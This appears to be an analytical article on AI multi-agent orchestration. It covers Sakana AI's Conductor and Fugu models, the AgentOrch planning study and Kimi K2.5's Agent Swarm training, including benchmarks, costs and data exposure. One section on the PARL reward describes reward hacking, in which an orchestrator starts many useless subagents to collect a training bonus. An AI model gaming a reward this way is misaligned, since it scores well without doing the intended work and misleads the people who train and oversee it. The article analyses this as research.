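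Sakana AI also ran a controlled comparison in which workers could write at most 4,096 tokens and reason as little as their settings permitted. The Conductor averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks, against 64.1% for the best single worker. Letting each worker revise its answer up to five times raised the best single-worker score only to 64.5%, and a token limit five times as high raised it to 67.6%. Mixture-of-Agents reached 62.1%. On AIME, the Conductor led the best worker by 20 points under these limits, compared with 2.5 points in the main test. Much of what the workflow adds is probably planning and checking that a strong model does itself when it can reason at greater length.

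By Sakana AI's own figures, the Conductor costs 2.4 cents per question, while MasRouter, which selects from ready-made team structures, costs 1.3. This contradicts the company's claim that every competing multi-agent method except RouterDC, a simple router, costs more to run than the Conductor. The Conductor was far more accurate than MasRouter, and it was cheaper than Mixture-of-Agents, which cost 4.9 cents. On MMLU, the Conductor also beat the majority answer from five GPT-5 calls, and it cost 0.9 cents against 1.4 for the five calls. A single GPT-5 call would cost about a fifth of that 1.4 cents, so the Conductor was still roughly three times as expensive as asking GPT-5 once.

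### Better instructions or better choice of workers?

The Conductor could be ahead because it writes good instructions or because it picks the right workers. Two experiments help to separate these.

In the first, Sakana AI retrained the Conductor without written subtasks. The model still chose the workers and access lists, but every worker received the same instruction to solve the user's question. Accuracy fell by less than a point on three benchmarks and by 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench, where a solution has to satisfy many detailed requirements. The average was still 70.5%, well above any single worker in the controlled comparison.

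The second experiment kept the written subtasks and gave every step to GPT-5:

| System | AIME 2025 (%) | BigCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Conductor, every worker GPT-5 | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 | 69.8 |
| Conductor, all workers | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 72.9 |

Dividing the work and writing instructions added 1.2 points, and using different workers added another 3.1. Some of that second gain came from routine jobs such as checking format. GPT-5 kept breaking BigCodeBench's formatting rules, for example by adding extra information to a chart's title, and a final check by the much weaker Qwen3-32B fixed this in several cases.

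Choosing workers therefore seems to matter more overall, while instructions matter mainly for complicated programming tasks. Results from a smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters support this. It learned to choose the same workers as the 7B model but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, which Sakana AI attributes to the weaker instructions it wrote. In one case, a user wanted only the final result, and the small Conductor passed that restriction on to the first worker, so the next worker had no reasoning to check.

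Sakana AI tested whether the Conductor needed training by replacing it with untrained models. With all seven workers available, GPT-5 did badly as a conductor, often giving the final check to a weak open model that broke the output format. With only the three strongest workers, an untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the trained Conductor on AIME and GPQA Diamond. It trailed by 2.7 points on BigCodeBench and by 13.6 on LiveCodeBench, the only one of these four benchmarks that also supplied training problems.

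Sakana AI concludes that the untrained models had misconceptions about the workers, such as not realising that Claude was weaker on LiveCodeBench. But it says it used an identical prompting setup, which identifies workers only by number. If GPT-5 and Gemini also saw only numbers, they could not have known which worker was Claude, and part of the trained model's lead came from having learned the numbering. A fairer test would have given the untrained models a description of each worker.

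### When the pool changes

Sakana AI prepared the Conductor for times when some of its seven workers are unavailable with a short extra round of training, in which it could use only a random subset of them for each question. With only the open models, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the token limits, and its results with only the closed models did not get worse. But the subsets all came from the same seven workers, so these results don't show how the Conductor would handle a newly released model.

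Wu and Lu (2026) ran that test in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*. They retrained the Conductor on six small open models, then replaced them with four it had never used, assigning the new models to the existing numbers. In their own system, DeOrch, a planner divides the task without information about which models are the workers, and a separate program picks workers by their results on about 56,000 test problems.

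| System | Familiar workers | New workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| All workers in parallel, answers combined | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| DeOrch | 51.5 | 50.2 |

With new workers, the Conductor's advantage over the best single worker almost vanished, as one would expect if what it knows about each worker is tied to that worker's number. Even with familiar workers, it did worse than simply asking all of them. Wu and Lu were testing a competitor to their own system, and the small open models used as workers may leave the Conductor less to exploit than GPT-5 and Gemini did. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a trained Conductor can manage any set of workers.

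### Letting the Conductor call itself

Because the Conductor writes its plan in advance, it cannot adjust the plan to what the workers find. Sakana AI partly addresses this with recursion. After a workflow runs, the Conductor receives the workflow and its final answer, then either accepts the answer by writing three empty lists or writes a new workflow. It learned to do this in 20 more training iterations. A cap on the number of calls prevents an endless loop. Recursive language models instead make their recursive calls from inside a program.

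Under the token limits, recursion raised the BigCodeBench score from 37.8% to 40.0% and the GPQA Diamond score from 81.3% to 82.3%, and left the AIME score unchanged. These gains amount to about three programming tasks and two science questions, and required up to twice as many worker calls. On BigCodeBench, the Conductor sensibly used the second round to move work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini.

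The Conductor's judgement of finished work is harder to assess. In the paper's example of an accepted answer, the user asks whether the letters a and b are ever adjacent in a string, but the workers' code counts the ways of transforming one string into another. The Conductor accepts this as correct and returns it. Either Sakana AI mixed up two problems when preparing the example, or the Conductor approved a solution to the wrong problem.

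### Planning ahead against reacting at each step

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs (2026)*, a survey of agent workflows, calls approaches like the Conductor's "construct-then-execute". Orchestrator-8B instead chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. *E³-Orch* falls between the two, planning as far as the next milestone. The Conductor and Orchestrator-8B papers can't show which approach is better, because they used different workers and mostly different benchmarks.

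Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *AgentOrch*, using single models that called software tools. They took 650 business procedures from Workato, a workflow automation company where several of the researchers work, and made 3,220 variants with different inputs, branches and failures. A procedure might require checking for duplicates before creating a customer record. In one condition, the model wrote a complete executable workflow before seeing any inputs, and the same workflow then ran on every variant. In the other, the model made one tool call at a time and read each result. Both conditions used the same 64 tools in a simulated environment.

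Half of the main measure, orchestration accuracy, depends on whether the run caused the right changes, and half on whether it followed the prescribed procedure, with the right tools, order and arguments. All 31 models in the main comparison scored higher when reacting than when planning ahead. The gap was 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, which scored 59.9% planning ahead and 68.4% reacting.

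The gap between planning ahead and reacting is much wider under a stricter measure, which counts a run as correct only if both the changes and the final output are right. Claude Opus 5 scored 32.3% planning ahead and 55.3% reacting. That 23-point gap is only slightly smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25.7 points.

Planning ahead takes much less compute when a plan is reused. Claude Opus 5 made 650 calls to write its plans and 11,964 to work step by step. Most of that saving depends on running each plan on about five variants, whereas the Conductor writes a new plan for every question. Qwen3.8-27B used an average of 1,652 output tokens per plan and 1,760 per step-by-step run, so a plan that runs only once saves very little output.

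Averaged over the models, the accuracy of planning ahead fell from 18.8% on procedures with one or two tool calls to 8.3% on those with six or more, while the accuracy of reacting stayed between 45% and 47%. Showing six models the inputs before they planned lowered their average accuracy by only 0.18 points, so lack of information about the inputs was not the main problem.

The planners mostly got the exact form of the workflow wrong. In a replanning experiment, the researchers ran each workflow, showed the model what had happened, and had it rewrite the whole workflow, up to three times. This raised orchestration accuracy by an average of 6.18 points across eight models, and by 6.13 on variants that had supplied no feedback. For the three models they examined more closely, 92.6% of the gain came from repairing workflows that had been invalid from the start, usually because a tool's arguments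 or a reference to an earlier result was wrong. A checker can find such errors without running anything, and giving the model only the checker's error messages recovered about three quarters of the gain.

The Conductor avoids most of these errors because its subtasks are in ordinary language, and a capable worker can follow a loosely worded instruction. But its plans are more rigid than AgentOrch's, which can contain loops, branches and instructions for handling a failure. The Conductor's three lists cannot express "if the program crashes, try something else". This matters little for a self-contained exam question. But with the folder of sales files, where one spreadsheet has an unexpected column name, a worker would have to notice and fix the problem within its own step.

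Training helped planners too. Liu, Huang and colleagues trained five models on 3,000 other procedures paired with complete workflows, first by imitation and then with GRPO, which rewarded similarity to the reference workflow without running anything. Using the better version of each model, they found that orchestration accuracy rose by an average of 12.18 points (from 6.8 to 19.9 across models). Imitation produced most of the gain, and GRPO added to it for three of the five models. The strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, went from 28.6% to 42.0%, but it had scored 53.3% by reacting, without any of this training. The researchers did not train any model to react, so the gap between trained planners and trained reactors could be as large as before.

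## How Sakana Fugu presents a team of models as one model

In June 2026, Sakana AI released two commercial models based on its orchestration research, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. A customer sends a request to one address and gets back one reply, as with any other model, while Sakana AI's software chooses the workers. Fugu passes each request to one worker. Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor and writes workflows of up to five steps, so it is slower than Fugu. At launch, the available workers included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

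### Why Fugu dropped TRINITY's roles

Fugu grew out of a research system that Xu, Sun and colleagues built at Sakana AI around the same time as the Conductor (*TRINITY*, 2025). In that system, a coordinator with only 0.6 billion parameters directs seven larger models. On each turn, the coordinator reads the question and everything the models have written so far, then picks a model and gives it one of three roles. A Thinker plans or criticises, a Worker carries out part of the task, and a Verifier judges whether the solution is correct and complete. The process ends when a Verifier accepts the solution or the system reaches its turn limit, normally five.

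The roles helped a little. Without them, TRINITY's average score on four benchmarks fell from 70.4% to 67.0%. Most of the drop came from mathematics and general reasoning, while the score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions barely changed. When Xu and colleagues kept the roles but gave every turn to GPT-5, the average was 66.0%, so choosing the role and choosing the model mattered about equally.

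Fugu doesn't assign roles, so whichever model it selects receives the request as a worker. Sakana AI removed the roles to simplify the decision and shorten the delay. The roles were probably also less useful in Fugu's setting, where a model in a coding harness can run a program's tests. TRINITY's models could not use tools, so a Verifier had to judge a program by reading it.

Fugu never divides the work, so it is a router rather than a full orchestrator. But it chooses a model on every turn, so it can switch models many times during a long programming job. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.5 fetched two versions of a program and started to merge them. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which found that neither version contained the right rule and worked it out from scratch.

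### Choosing a worker without writing a word

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and normally uses them to predict the next word. Fugu passes one hidden state to a selection head, a small added layer that scores each worker, and the scores determine which worker gets the request. Fugu writes no text, so the decision adds little delay.

The selection head can be tiny. TRINITY's hidden state has 1,024 numbers and its head produces ten scores, seven for the models and three for the roles, which takes 10,240 weights. Training also adjusts a small part of the language model underneath. Any matrix of weights W can be written as

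W = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains a strength for each direction, called a singular value. Fugu's training rescales the singular values and leaves the directions alone. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries but only 1,000 singular values. TRINITY trained fewer than 20,000 numbers in total, and leaving the singular values untouched lowered its average score by 2.6 points.

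A head this small can work only if the hidden state already holds the relevant information. Xu and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier on the hidden states, and it identified which of the four benchmarks each question came from without error. The coordinator can evidently recognise a kind of task, but it is less clear that it can tell which model suits a particular question within a benchmark. *The Routing Plateau* found ordinary routers weak at this.

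### Soft targets and evolutionary search

Fugu's training has two stages. In the first, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions with known answers. A worker's score s is the average of its results. A softmax function then turns the scores into a target probability for each worker j:

p(j) = exp(s(j) / τ) / Σ exp(s(k) / τ)

The sum runs over all workers k, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the target probability is concentrated on the best one. Suppose three workers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the temperature is 0.3. Dividing the scores by the temperature gives 3, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. These add up to 30.2, so the target probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the best worker's probability would be about 0.95.

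Training moves Fugu's probabilities towards these targets. If two workers score 0.90 and 0.88, their soft targets at a temperature of 0.3 are 0.52 and 0.48, and picking either worker gives nearly the same score. Labelling the best worker as correct and all others as wrong would be simpler, but it would exaggerate such small differences. The scores measure only correctness, so this stage does not train Fugu to prefer cheaper workers.

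Isolated questions don't test much of what matters in programming work. Some models plan well but are unreliable at editing files or using tools, and others do better in a coding harness than their exam results suggest. The second stage therefore uses complete programming tasks, based on sessions in the widely used coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Measuring every option is no longer practical, because the best worker for one turn depends on what happened in earlier turns. With three workers and 20 turns, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of workers.

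Sakana AI instead used sep-CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. It starts from the current parameters θ and makes a set of slightly altered candidates:

candidate = θ + σDz

Here z is a list of random numbers, σ sets the overall size of the changes, and D adjusts that size for each parameter. Each candidate directs several complete runs, and its score is the share that succeed. The method then takes a weighted average of the random changes behind the best candidates, adds it to θ, and starts again. TRINITY used 32 candidates with 16 runs each, or 512 complete runs per round. The method avoids the credit assignment problem because it doesn't require identifying which choice of worker made a run succeed, but it needs many runs.

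Xu and colleagues tested the alternatives on TRINITY with comparable budgets. On LiveCodeBench, the evolved coordinator scored 61.5%, one trained on labelled examples scored 59.2%, and one trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 25.3%. Even after training, the REINFORCE coordinator chose among the models almost evenly. Reinforcement learning with GRPO worked well for Orchestrator-8B and the Conductor, but they had billions of trainable parameters and wrote out their decisions, while TRINITY had fewer than 20,000 and got one noisy success signal per run.

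### What tool calls add to a workflow

Fugu-Ultra uses the Conductor's training method, including its reward and GRPO, but its workers can also call tools, for example to read a file or run a test. The customer's harness carries out each call and sends back the result in a new request.

In a single-agent system, every tool result goes back to the same model, but in Fugu-Ultra any worker might have made the call. Suppose one worker is merging the sales manager's spreadsheets and calls a tool to open the March file, while another is due to search the emails. When the contents of the March file arrive, the system has to return them to the first worker, along with that worker's subtask and earlier calls. Fugu-Ultra therefore records which worker made each call and where that worker belongs in the workflow.

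The system also has to determine how much workers see of one another's tool calls. Sakana AI argues that if they see everything, the rest follow the first worker to explore the files and add little. The company calls this orchestration collapse. It differs from the routing collapse that *SkillOrchestra* described, where an orchestrator keeps picking the same model, because here different models end up doing the same work.

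To prevent it, Fugu-Ultra isolates workers from one another within a workflow. Each worker sees its own tool calls and any earlier results its access list allows. In a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software engineering problems, users of an access-control program got an error when they registered a second security device. Claude Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server's code without finding the cause. GPT-5.5 then started over and found a timing bug in the program on the user's side. Opus used that finding to write the fix.

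Fugu-Ultra lets all workers see the tool calls from earlier workflows in the conversation, so they can avoid repeating work. If the sales manager later asked for profits by region, completely isolated workers would have to open and inspect the same spreadsheets again.

The compromise seems reasonable, but Sakana AI supports it with an argument and selected examples rather than by testing Fugu-Ultra without isolation or without shared memory. Shared memory could also bring the original problem back. If the first team dropped the March data, the team handling the follow-up question starts with a record of the first team's approach and may well repeat the mistake.

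### Clear wins, narrow wins and losses

Sakana AI compared both models with three of their worker models on eleven benchmarks. The table shows six of the benchmarks, and its last row gives the average of all eleven.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
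| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| MRCRv2 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |
| Average of eleven | 70.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best of its three workers on seven of the eleven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.2 points, or five questions out of 2,500. GPT-5.5 alone did better than Fugu-Ultra on MRCRv2, which tests whether a model can find several pieces of information in a long text.

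Using the best of these workers for each benchmark would give an average score of 72.8. Fugu-Ultra beats that by about 1.5 points, the same margin the Conductor achieved in its main test, but Fugu scores below 72.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu scored about the same as GPT-5.5 and ten points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. Both models were in its pool, so it would have scored higher by sending every request to Opus.

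Most of the workers' scores come from their makers or from public leaderboards. The systems therefore often ran in different harnesses, so a gap of a few tenths of a point means little. For SWE-Bench Pro, Sakana AI ran its own models in a deliberately minimal harness, which may have understated Fugu-Ultra's lead there.

Sakana AI also tested Fugu-Ultra on AutoResearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that help. Each run had 123 experiments and took about 14 hours. Results are in bits per byte, which measures how well the small model predicts text, and lower is better. Over three runs with different random seeds, Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 ± 0.0019 and the best single model 0.9781 ± 0.0011. The difference of 0.0007 is about half its standard error, which is too small to show that either system is better. The test does show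 that Fugu-Ultra did better than the weakest model, which averaged 0.9822 ± 0.0017. Two of the three single models varied less between runs than Fugu-Ultra did, although Sakana AI credits Fugu-Ultra with greater consistency.

The gap was wider in a test on classical Japanese letters, whose writers scattered the characters across the page. Each system wrote a program to recover the reading order and improved it over many rounds. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, while the best single model's program scored 0.642. However, Sakana AI does not mention holding back any letters for the final test, so the programs may have partly adapted to the 25 letters used to score them.

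### Independence from a single provider

Sakana AI promotes Fugu as a way to avoid depending on a single provider, as well as for its benchmark scores. Its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, argues that a government, bank or infrastructure operator takes a serious risk by relying on one company's model. The announcement cites export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as proof that access can disappear overnight. The models in Fugu's pool can be swapped, so if one provider cuts off access, requests can go to another. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also links the interest in orchestrators to US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

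The argument works well if Fugu loses only one provider. The selection head scores each worker separately, so Fugu can ignore a missing worker and use the next best. But the three workers that Sakana AI named in June all came from American companies, so a single change in US policy could affect all of them. The company's claim to offer frontier capability "without the risk of export controls" was therefore too strong. Losing even one worker could also hurt performance. Without Claude Opus 4.8, Fugu-Ultra would have had to reach its score of 73.7 on SWE-Bench Pro mainly with two models that scored below 60.

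Replacing a lost model takes longer than ignoring it, because the orchestrator has to learn what the replacement is good at. On the product page, also titled *Sakana Fugu*, the company says it expects to spend about two weeks training and testing updated models after a new frontier model comes out. Wu and Lu's test of the Conductor suggests that this work is necessary, because the Conductor's advantage almost vanished with workers it had never used.

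The pool has changed several times since June. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points from an update that added newer workers at the same price. Better workers may explain much of the gain, but Sakana AI did not separate their effect from that of better orchestration. In September, Sakana AI released Fugu-Ultra v2 and a cheaper model, Fugu Max, whose larger pool includes NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. It also has a cybersecurity version, Fugu Cyber.

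Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) offers better evidence of independence than the June release did. Fugu-Ultra v2 had no access to Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, yet it had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. One of those five was Sakana AI's own internal benchmark. On Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data, it scored 48.3 against 29.5 for Fable 5. The company describes the pool as "open and specialized models" that do not depend on any individual proprietary frontier model. It doesn't list them all, though, and the pool could still include closed models other than those three. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the system would still work if the large American companies all withdrew access to their models.

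Customers also come to depend on Sakana AI instead of a model maker. The company does not serve the EU or the rest of the European Economic Area while it works to comply with European rules, including the GDPR data protection law. For the same reason, in December 2026 it excluded companies operating in the EU, the UK and Switzerland from its start-up credits.

OpenRouter's *Fugu Ultra v2* gives outside measurements of speed and reliability. OpenRouter is a marketplace for AI models, and its only supplier for Fugu-Ultra v2 was Sakana AI. Over three days, 87.42% of requests to the model succeeded. The typical delay was 8.49 seconds, and the model generated 7 tokens per second, so a 700-token reply takes about 100 seconds to generate. Three days is a short sample, and the evidence on answer quality still comes mainly from Sakana AI.

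### What a customer pays for

Fugu-Ultra v2 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with higher rates for very long inputs. Fugu currently charges the rate of the most expensive model in the customer's pool. In January 2027, it will switch to fixed rates starting at $5 and $25. Sakana AI promises never to add several models' fees together.

That promise covers the price per token, not the number of tokens. OpenRouter explains that customers of Fugu-Ultra v2 also pay for the tokens the system uses for orchestration. Three workers reading the same long file can therefore cost far more than one model reading it once, even at the same rate. Sakana AI gave a cost per task for the Conductor but not for the June benchmarks, so customers can't judge whether the extra 4.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro are worth the money.

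Sakana AI offers Fugu Max to address concerns about cost. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and the company says its output price is 40–60% lower than those of three comparable single models. This comparison is also per token, so the saving on a finished task depends on how many tokens the orchestration uses.

### Who receives the data, and where the code runs

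Sakana AI hides which models handle a request and how they work together because it treats this information as proprietary. A customer who sends in a confidential contract cannot find out which company's model read it. If the reply contains a mistake, the customer also cannot tell which model made it.

Sakana AI responds to the privacy concern by letting Fugu customers exclude particular models in their settings. It also presents the choice of providers as a way to meet privacy and compliance rules without retraining. This is stronger protection than ToolOrchestra's preference vector, where a weight of 0 left a call to an outside service unrewarded but still possible. But the customer learns only which companies might have received the contract. Fugu-Ultra and Fugu Max have fixed pools with no opt-outs, although Sakana AI invites large customers to ask for special arrangements. *Fugu Blends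 Models Task by Task* argues that developers with full control of the pool could switch models on and off according to how sensitive the material is. Among the standard products, only Fugu comes close to offering that, but Sakana AI recommends a different one for the hardest problems.

The code that the workers write usually runs on the customer's side. The public repository for Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* provides a command that installs Fugu in Codex or Claude Code on the customer's computer. Codex or Claude Code then runs the tool calls, and any sandbox comes from that harness or the customer. Neither the repository nor the technical report describes a sandbox supplied by Sakana AI. Web search appears to be an exception. It is built into Fugu-Ultra v2, and Fugu Max's searches and page fetches cost $0.007 each, which suggests that Sakana AI handles those calls on its side.

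This arrangement limits what a sandbox can do. All the tool calls reach the harness under one model name, so the harness cannot give a trusted worker more permissions than an unfamiliar one. The sandbox can stop a program from sending the sales manager's customer list to an outside address. But when a worker calls a tool to read that list, the harness sends the contents to Sakana AI in the next request, and Sakana AI passes them on to a company the manager cannot identify.

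## How Kimi K2.5 was trained to divide work among parallel subagents

The Conductor and Fugu-Ultra write workflows of at most five steps. Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can start up to 100 subagents for one task and run them in parallel. Moonshot AI calls this mode Agent Swarm. The model can also do a whole task alone, so it has to decide whether to delegate.

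In swarm mode, the orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and another that gives the subagent a task. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a single message when it finishes. With the sales manager's folder, the orchestrator might give each monthly spreadsheet to a different subagent. The subagent with the March file couldn't know that its column name differed from the one in the other files, and the orchestrator would find out only if the subagent mentioned the name.

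Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* presents the design as a response to the limits of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A single agent surveying a hundred companies fills its window and then has to reason from summaries of what it has read. With subagents, each gets its own window. The company also argues that independent subagents avoid groupthink, which is doubtful because they all run on K2.5 and probably share its misconceptions. In Sakana AI's experiment with the Conductor, using different models improved results more than dividing the work did, and Agent Swarm can only divide the work.

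### Training the orchestrator and freezing the subagents

The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), calls the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The team trained one orchestrator and gave it frozen subagents, which ran on copies of the model saved earlier in training (checkpoints). The orchestrator received the subagents' messages as observations, much like search results.

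Moonshot AI chose to freeze its subagents while training the orchestrator, whereas NVIDIA and Sakana AI had no way to retrain GPT-5. Training the subagents too would have created a credit assignment problem, because a single reward would often have reinforced the wrong behavior in them. It could have made training unstable as well, since an instruction that worked earlier might fail after the subagents changed. Freezing them also let the team save computing power by starting with small subagents and switching to larger ones later.

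The drawback is that this training doesn't teach the subagents to do their job better. If they tend to leave doubts out of their messages, the orchestrator can only work around this, for example by asking about doubts explicitly or having a second subagent check the result. The orchestrator may also have picked up habits that suit the older and smaller subagents it trained with.

### Bonuses for delegating

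The PARL reward has three terms:

R = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

r_perf measures how well the rollout did the task, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over training.

The bonus for starting subagents is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. This can easily happen early in training. A model that delegates badly does worse with subagents than without them, so reinforcement learning makes delegation rarer before the model learns to do it well.

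Rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents creates the opposite problem, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator starts many subagents to collect the bonus, without dividing the task usefully. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing the intended work. The finishing bonus discourages this, because subagents often fail to complete tasks that make little sense.

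Suppose that both weights start at 0.2 and that each term runs from 0 to 1:

| Rollout | Bonus for starting | Bonus for finishing | Task outcome | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Divides the task, all subtasks finish, right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Starts 50 subagents, 5 finish, wrong | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
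| Works alone, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, the orchestrator gets more reward for dividing a task than for working alone, even when both give the right answer. It also gets more reward for creating many useless subagents than for failing alone. If the bonuses stayed, it would learn to delegate easy tasks that it could do faster by itself. The finishing bonus would not prevent this, because the orchestrator could get both bonuses in full by handing out trivial subtasks. Once the bonus weights reach zero, delegation increases the reward only if it improves the result or helps the rollout finish within its limits.

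The algorithm also limits the bonus's influence. Like GRPO, it subtracts the group's average reward, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a hard task has only two rollouts, the last two in the table. GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as it gives a right and a wrong answer. K2.5's algorithm gives them +0.11 and −0.11, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a right and a wrong answer.

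### Counting critical steps

The bonuses fade, but a limit on the length of each rollout keeps up the pressure to work in parallel. The limit counts critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

The sum runs over the stages of a rollout. S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the number taken by the subagent that takes the most steps in that stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If it divides the same 52 steps into 18, 17 and 17, the stage has 19. Starting more subagents reduces the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest branch.

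Critical steps measure waiting time, not total work. Fifty subagents that take 18 steps each do 900 steps of work, but these count as only 19 critical steps. ToolOrchestra's reward included the price of every call, while the PARL reward has no term for total work, so PARL training does little to discourage expensive swarms.

The training tasks also encouraged delegation. The Kimi Team wrote prompts that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step and tool limits, such as searching many independent sources, reading very long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel. Both accuracy and the average number of parallel subagents rose during training. K2.5 evidently learned to delegate when it had to, but these tasks offer little practice in recognising when one agent is enough.

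### How much of the gain is extra context?

The table includes Kimi K2.6, the successor that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, with scores from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*.

| Model and benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7 | n/a | 79.0 |
| K2.5, Moonshot AI's in-house test | 41.6 | n/a | 58.3 |
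| K2.6, BrowseComp | n/a | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| K2.6, WideSearch | n/a | 80.8 | n/a |

The Kimi Team presents the BrowseComp result as a gain of 17.8 points over a single agent. But the single agent had a context window of 256,000 tokens, and the team counted a question as failed if the agent filled it. A crude fix called discard-all, which throws away the history whenever it gets too long, raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, about four fifths of that gain, without any subagents.

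The swarm still beat discard-all by 3.5 points with K2.5 and by 3.1 with K2.6. The K2.5 scores come from single runs, and a 3.5-point gap on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions is only about two standard errors. The similar gap with K2.6 makes it less likely that the difference is due to chance.

More searching, as well as better coordination, could explain the remaining gap. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps, but each subagent could take 100, and one orchestrator step could start a group of subagents. The swarm could therefore search far more in total, and Anthropic found that token use alone explained most of the variance on this benchmark. The Kimi Team also reports that the swarm needed far fewer critical steps than discard-all, but this measure favours the swarm because it ignores every subagent except the slowest.

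WideSearch tests whether a system can collect many facts from different sources. Its score, item-level F1, combines the share of reported items that are right with the share of right items that the system found. The swarm again beat a single agent without context management, this time by 6.3 points. K2.6 later scored 80.8, higher than K2.5's swarm, as a single agent that hid old tool results when its context window filled up. K2.6 is a better model, so this doesn't show how much K2.5 would have gained from the same method. The largest gain outside BrowseComp was 16.7 points, on a test that Moonshot AI designed to reward parallel work, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

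Results from Moonshot AI's next model weaken its earlier claim that the context problem of single agents is "a structural ceiling". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4 with a window of a million tokens and no context management. This beats the K2.6 swarm, though K3 is also a much larger model. The bigger window may not be necessary, since K3's main BrowseComp score, which codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives as 91.2, comes from a set-up that compacts the context at 300,000 tokens.

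### Is it 4.5 times faster?

The evidence for speed is stronger, though it comes from one benchmark. On WideSearch, the Kimi Team measured how long each system took to reach a given score. To reach 30%, the single agent took 1.8 units of time and the swarm about 0.6, so the swarm was roughly three times as fast. To reach 70%, they took about 7.0 and 1.6, so the swarm was about 4.5 times as fast. The swarm's time almost tripled between the two targets, although the team describes it as nearly constant.

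Moonshot AI says in its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, that the swarm cuts critical steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5, and that this reduces waiting time by a factor of "up to" 4.5. The product page *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* states more generally that the swarm completes tasks about 4.5 times faster. The claimed speed-up is the same even though K2.6 can run 300 subagents instead of 100. Adding subagents can't shorten a task once its longest branch determines the total time, and many tasks have a branch that can't be divided.

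### What later Kimi models changed

According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, K2.6 also relies on PARL. It uses more subagents and raises the limit on coordinated steps from 1,500 to 4,000. Its swarms can deliver several kinds of files in one run. In one example, the user uploaded a CV, and 100 subagents found 100 suitable jobs in California and wrote a customised CV for each. Few people would check a hundred CVs line by line, so an invented qualification could easily go unnoticed.

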